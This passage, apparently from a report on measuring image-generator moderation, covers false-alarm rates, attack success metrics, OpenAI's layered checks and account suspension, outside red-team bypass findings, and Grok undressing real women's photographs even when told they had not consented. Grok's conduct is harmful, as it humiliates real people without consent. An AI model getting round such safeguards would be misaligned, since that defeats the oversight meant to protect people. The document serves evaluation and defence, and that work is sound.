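| Not flagged | 27 | 980,818 |

Only 973 of the 19,155 alarms would be correct, or about 5%. Raising recall to 100% would add just 27 correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly one-nineteenth of the measured rate.

The measured false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from two false alarms in 110 harmless cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 6.4%. About 30% of alarms would be right if the true rate were 0.2%, and 1.5% if it were 6.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 110 cases were 55 stories, each in two languages, and the monitor may make the same mistake in both.

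To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 independent harmless sessions with no false alarms. These should be ordinary sessions from the service, since matched pairs are deliberately difficult.

Missed harm is much harder to measure on live traffic. In the example, reviewers would have to read about 36,000 unflagged sessions, on average, to find one harmful session that the monitor had missed. Operators therefore have to estimate recall mainly from harmful cases that testers create or collect.

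### Why attack success rates can't be ranked across papers

If one paper reports an attack success rate of 20% and another reports 40%, the second system isn't necessarily less safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. More patients would make each figure more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

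Several choices change the rate even when the system stays the same:

| Choice | How it changes the rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt set | Plain requests are easier to block than carefully disguised ones |
| Turn limit | A longer session gives the attacker more chances to adjust |
| Retries | Counting the best of several tries raises the rate |
| Judge | A stricter judge counts more pictures as prohibited |
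| Stopping rule | Some testers stop at the first refusal, while others continue |
| Failed requests | Leaving them out of the total raises the rate |

Suppose testers send each of 100 prompts 10 times and get 50 prohibited pictures, so 5% of attempts succeed. The share of prompts that succeed at least once depends on how those pictures are spread across the prompts. It is 40% if they come from 40 different prompts, but only 5% if five prompts succeed every time and the rest never do.

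Leaving out failed attempts has a smaller effect. GPT Image 2's 99.0% rate in the hateful-story study covers only completed stories, but the rate for all 990 attempts was about 93%.

A fair comparison runs both systems on the same prompts with the same turn limit, retries, judge and stopping rule. Comparisons also need a measure of uncertainty, which is often missing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

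### People who adapt and generators that fail

A fixed test set measures how a check handles requests written in advance, but a real attacker can change a request after each refusal. The average result on the set may therefore be a poor guide to whether an attacker can eventually get a request through. Suppose a filter blocks 950 of 1,000 test prompts. An attacker who finds one of the 50 that pass can reuse and share it, and the filter gives no protection against that wording.

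Publishing the test set makes the problem worse, because developers may adjust a filter until it catches the published prompts, which raises its score without necessarily improving its protection against new ones. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend updating test sets and fixing the number of attempts in advance. Testers of an image service could keep some cases secret and let skilled people or an automated attacker respond to refusals, then report the attackers' success rate after one, five and 20 attempts.

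A generator can also have a low rate of unsafe pictures because it draws badly. Zhu and colleagues gave 11 generators the same 669 harmful requests and had model judges score how fully each picture achieved the harmful goal.

| Generator | Requests refused | Pictures scoring above 4 out of 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 62.5% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 38.4% |
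| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.4% | 16.6% |

Wan 2.7 Image produced the least harmful pictures of these generators, but it also refused the fewest requests. Its pictures were less harmful because they followed the prompts less well. Across all 11 generators, the rank correlation between following the prompt and achieving the harmful goal was 0.96. Some of this correlation is built in, since a generator can't fulfill a harmful request without following it, and the same judges gave both scores. But the refusal rates alone show that Wan's low harm score did not come from being better at refusing harmful requests.

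Testers can separate the two explanations for a low harm rate by giving each generator harmless requests of similar difficulty. If a generator also fails at those, its harm rate will probably rise when the next version draws better.

### What to report

A report of results should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and decide whether it applies to their own service:

- The policy, and the exact product, version, settings and test date.
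- The unit judged, the source of the cases, and how closely the harmless cases match the harmful ones.
- The number of harmful and harmless cases, with recall, the false-positive rate and confidence intervals for each kind of content.
- The rules for turns, retries, stopping and failed requests, and whether attackers could adapt.
- Who labeled the cases and how often they agreed, plus the error rates of any model judge and whether the results correct for them.
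- The expected share of correct alarms at a realistic rate of harm.
- The delay and cost per request, including slow cases as well as the average.

The number of model calls a method needs can change which method is best. The more accurate version of GPT-5.4 in *FVH-Bench* needed an average of 1.57 calls per picture instead of one. On a service that makes 4 billion pictures a week, that would add nearly 2.3 billion calls a week. An operator might use the more accurate version only on easily misused formats, such as documents and app screens, and the report should then give results for that arrangement.

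## How deployed services have fared

Public evidence on moderation in live services comes from developers' own tests, outside testers and incidents. A developer can run thousands of prompts and record which check caught each one, but it also chooses the prompts, the grader and what to publish. Outside testers can find failures that the developer's prompts missed, but they usually can't tell which check failed, and they often don't report how many attempts they made. Incidents show how people use a service when nobody is testing it, although by then someone may have been harmed.

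### OpenAI's checks

In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes checks at three stages:

1. Language models compare the request with the policy and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. A "safety reasoning model", trained to consider both the policy and the intent of the prompt, checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. This stage includes a joint analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts to find malicious edits.
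3. The same model checks the finished picture before the user gets it.

The card for Images 2.0, published five months earlier, described a similar system with less emphasis on context. OpenAI wrote that text classifiers handled the first stage and that the reasoning model was trained to reason about content policies. The card didn't mention training the model to reason about intent, or analyzing the picture and prompt together. The cards are short, so some of these differences may be in the descriptions rather than the systems. But a service needs to analyze the picture and prompt together to distinguish a joke image of a dog in a jail cell from a fake image of a neighbor being arrested.

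OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, with a separate system card, so the results below apply to its predecessors. The new version can also make GIFs, whose frames have to be checked together, just like the panels of a picture story.

### What the cards disclose about conversation history

Neither the 2.0 card nor the 2.5 card specifies whether the live checks receive earlier turns. Both describe the checks in terms of a single request. The reasoning model receives everything "provided to the image generation tool", which could mean part of the conversation or only the latest instruction and its images.

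Some history may reach the checks indirectly, if ChatGPT includes details from earlier turns when it rewrites a request. But a rewritten prompt, like a summary, can omit the user's purpose.

OpenAI's 2025 system for 4o image generation could also have taken the conversation into account, because it relied first on the chat model to refuse requests, and a chat model normally has access to the conversation. The 2026 cards instead describe dedicated policy checks at that stage.

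The cards' main safety tests count prompts rather than sessions and give no separate result for gradual escalation. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that the model follows editing instructions more reliably over several turns. A generator that preserves more of each earlier edit is more useful both to illustrators and to users who escalate gradually.

### Results on prompts designed to break the rules

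OpenAI tested two versions of the 2.5 model, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts written to produce violations. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The table gives Sunburst's results by category. The last column is calculated from the published figures by dividing the number of blocked prompts by the sum of blocked prompts and unsafe pictures shown.

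| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked as a share of blocked and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
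| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

The service seems to handle sexual and hateful prompts differently. It blocked nearly all of the sexual prompts, while most of the hateful ones produced an image that the grader rated safe. If the blocking checks failed, it would therefore probably matter most for sexual content.

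Wrongdoing is the weakest category, perhaps because a picture that helps someone commit a crime, such as a forged document, can look ordinary. The published percentages fit a group of 245 prompts, of which the service blocked 25 and showed unsafe pictures for seven. Because the 78% is based on only those 32 prompts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 89%. Extremism seems to have had only 39 prompts, so its perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

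The last column may also overstate recall. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked if its moderation system stopped it and the user got no picture, but some of those prompts might have produced safe pictures. If half of them would have, the overall figure would fall from 95% to 91%, and the figure for wrongdoing from 78% to 64%.

Neither card reports how often the same checks block harmless requests, so these figures could improve because the checks became more accurate or because they became stricter.

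### Did the newer version get safer?

The difference between 1.09% and 1.64%, a reduction of about a third, was not statistically significant. Neither was any difference in unsafe pictures shown within a category. But Sunburst and Flare produced safe pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 (77.0% and 79.4%, against 75.2%). The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the newer generators draw safer pictures, but weak evidence that fewer unsafe ones reach users.

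The percentages fit a test of 3,112 prompts, the number in the 2.0 card, in which Sunburst showed 34 unsafe pictures and Images 2.0 showed 51. OpenAI compared the models using McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. It found no significant difference, but with these counts it would have found one if the models had shared more than about nine failures. Most of the prompts that got past one model therefore did not get past the other, so blocking the exact prompts that succeeded last time would do little to prevent the next failures.

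The two cards also report different failure rates for Images 2.0 in standard mode. The rate was 0.87% in its own card but 1.64%, nearly twice as high, as the baseline in the 2.5 card. The grader, the policies or the safeguards may have changed between the tests. The earlier test used the consensus of 10 judgments from its grader, but the later card doesn't describe its grader in similar detail. A reader who compared the 0.87% in the earlier card with the newer model's 1.09% in the later one would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

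All these prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion pictures made with OpenAI's services each week came from a prompt like these, a rate of 1.09% would still mean about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week.

### How much each check adds

Unlike the 2.5 card, the 2.0 card gives separate results for the prompt and image checks. OpenAI identified the prohibited pictures the generator had made, then measured how many each check would have caught.

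| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the two checks together caught 96.1% of the prohibited pictures. They would have caught 97.1% if their mistakes were independent, so their mistakes overlap only slightly more than independent ones would. The prompt check was weaker on its own, but it caught 60 prohibited pictures that the image check missed.

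In thinking mode, the model reasons and can use tools before it draws. The checks missed 12.5% of the prohibited pictures in this mode, about three times the share in standard mode, but the missed pictures made up almost the same share of all pictures in both modes. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The prohibited pictures that remain may be less obvious and so harder to catch. Recall, the share of prohibited pictures caught, is therefore a poor basis on its own for preferring standard mode.

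### Action against accounts

A session monitor can't connect one conversation with the next, so an abuser can start again after each refusal. Reviewing the account addresses this problem, but the two image cards describe reviewing whole conversations only for biological weapons. For Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert found that some generated pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI now has reasoning models and human reviewers look for biological misuse in past conversations. They also use the results of its image checks, and OpenAI suspends some accounts with a continuing pattern of misuse.

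OpenAI also monitors for the sexual exploitation of children. According to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company compares uploads with known illegal images and runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find new ones. Its child safety team reports the material it finds. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools* announced messages that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help.

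OpenAI has described a broader process for its video app, Sora. The *Sora 2 System Card* acknowledges that some misuse depends on context and requires more information to judge. According to the card, the company combines user reports, automated detection and human review to find patterns, then notifies users of any penalty and lets them respond. The *Sora 2* page adds that the safeguards are stricter for users who may be under 18.

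Suspending accounts can greatly reduce an abuser's chance of succeeding through repeated attempts. In the earlier example of the hateful-story monitor, an abuser had a 42% chance of success within 20 attempts. If the service suspended the account after three blocks, that chance would fall to about 8%, unless the abuser opened another account.

The same rule would wrongly penalize many frequent users if the service applied it automatically. With an independent false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, an illustrator would have about a 1.4% chance of reaching three false alarms in 50 turns, but an 88% chance in 500. Old alarms therefore need to expire, and a person should review the pattern before the service closes an account. Neither image card reports how many accounts OpenAI suspends or how many of those decisions it later reverses.

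Because some harmful pictures will get past moderation, OpenAI's Images 2.5 attaches information about a picture's origin to the file and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks can help a newspaper or social network identify a fake, but they don't help someone whose likeness is already in a humiliating picture.

### Checks at other companies

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares how two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, respond to unsafe prompts. On the T2ISafety benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream 4.5 had 40%. Both did poorly on violent and disturbing content.

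The two systems failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the prompt and draw something milder. Seedream relied on blocking, and when a request got past its filters, the result was often extremely toxic or disturbing. A service built like Seedream depends more on each filter because the generator offers little protection once they fail. But XSafeAI observed the systems only from the outside, so it can't be sure whether a milder picture came from a rewritten prompt or from a generator trained to avoid violence. The 52% figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's figures because the prompts and graders were different.

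Some services use the same outside classifiers to detect new sexual images of children. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that fewer than five commercial classifiers can do this. When platforms disclose which one they use, it is nearly always Thorn's or Google's. If one of these misses a type of image, many services probably miss it too. The article argues that the makers have little incentive to publish detailed results, because they have few competitors and their customers can't easily switch.

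OpenAI released its own classifier for others to use on November 16, 2026. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests on prepared data separately from tests on live traffic, and has a section on how to interpret precision in live use. Operators need that section because illegal images are rare in live traffic, which lowers precision.

### What outside testers found

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security services, found that ChatGPT could produce sexualized pictures of invented and real people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company informed OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings on February 19.

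Mindgard reported a second problem in June. According to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), ChatGPT produced sexualized and graphically violent pictures in response to a seemingly harmless prompt. OpenAI replied that it had acted on the findings. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* adds that OpenAI uses automated filters and human oversight, and that its terms forbid erotica and extreme gore.

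Accounts of OpenAI's response differ. Malwarebytes, another security company, reports that Mindgard contacted OpenAI in May and had apparently received no answer by June 22. But on June 19, B2B News had already reported a reply from OpenAI. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI answered journalists before it answered Mindgard.

The finding is credible, since OpenAI said it acted on it. The researcher also suggested that a dead woman in one of the pictures was based on a real person, or on a combination of murdered women. That claim is harder to support, because a generator can learn what injuries look like from films, medical images and news photographs, so the picture alone can't establish where the woman's appearance came from.

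In October 2026, White Circle, which sells AI security services, reported that recent image models from OpenAI and Google would produce nude pictures despite their safeguards. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) describes the method as working "with relative consistency" but doesn't give the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated.

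Both testers benefit commercially from finding weaknesses and have little reason to publicize unsuccessful attempts, so their reports don't reliably show how often the safeguards fail. These incentives are not a reason to doubt the failures they did report. Like the small audit of Nano Banana, these findings establish that a failure is possible.

They are also consistent with OpenAI's low failure rates, because a fixed test set may not include the kind of request that succeeded. The sexual category in OpenAI's September test seems to have contained only 193 prompts, one of which led Sunburst to produce an unsafe picture.

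TechCentral.ie reports that the British government's AI safety institute had found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested, so a weakness in one service does not show that it is worse than its competitors. In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, calls the contest over safeguards a "cat-and-mouse game". It would be more useful to compare services by how much time and skill each bypass required and whether it still worked after the developer's fix.

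### Grok and photographs of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted many of the edited pictures publicly, in reply to the requests. Users generally didn't need to disguise their requests, so better detection of indirect wording would have made little difference. The service should have had a rule against carrying out such requests even when they were stated plainly.

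X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Fewer people could make such pictures, and users were easier to identify, but the pictures were no less harmful. X then announced the restriction on putting real people in revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too.

Reuters reporters tested Grok that month with photographs of themselves and one another. According to Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in a first round and 29 of 43 in a second. In some cases the reporters told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and it still made the edit. Grok had the relevant context in those cases, so the problem was the rule or its enforcement.

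Compliance fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so the improvement could be due to chance. The reporters also chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble, so neither figure measures how often Grok would have mishandled ordinary edits. Still, Grok complied with about two thirds of the prompts in the second round, which shows that the announced restriction was not working reliably. Operators need to test the live product after changing a rule, as the Guardian's hijab test also illustrates.

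Because the pictures were public, outsiders such as WIRED could study what users had asked for. Most image services return pictures privately, so a similar pattern there could continue much longer before anyone outside the company noticed.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened formal investigations into X in January 2026. Opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law, but regulators can demand internal records. Those records could show what risks X had assessed before it released the feature and how quickly it responded to complaints, information that developers' published test scores and outsiders' experiments cannot provide.
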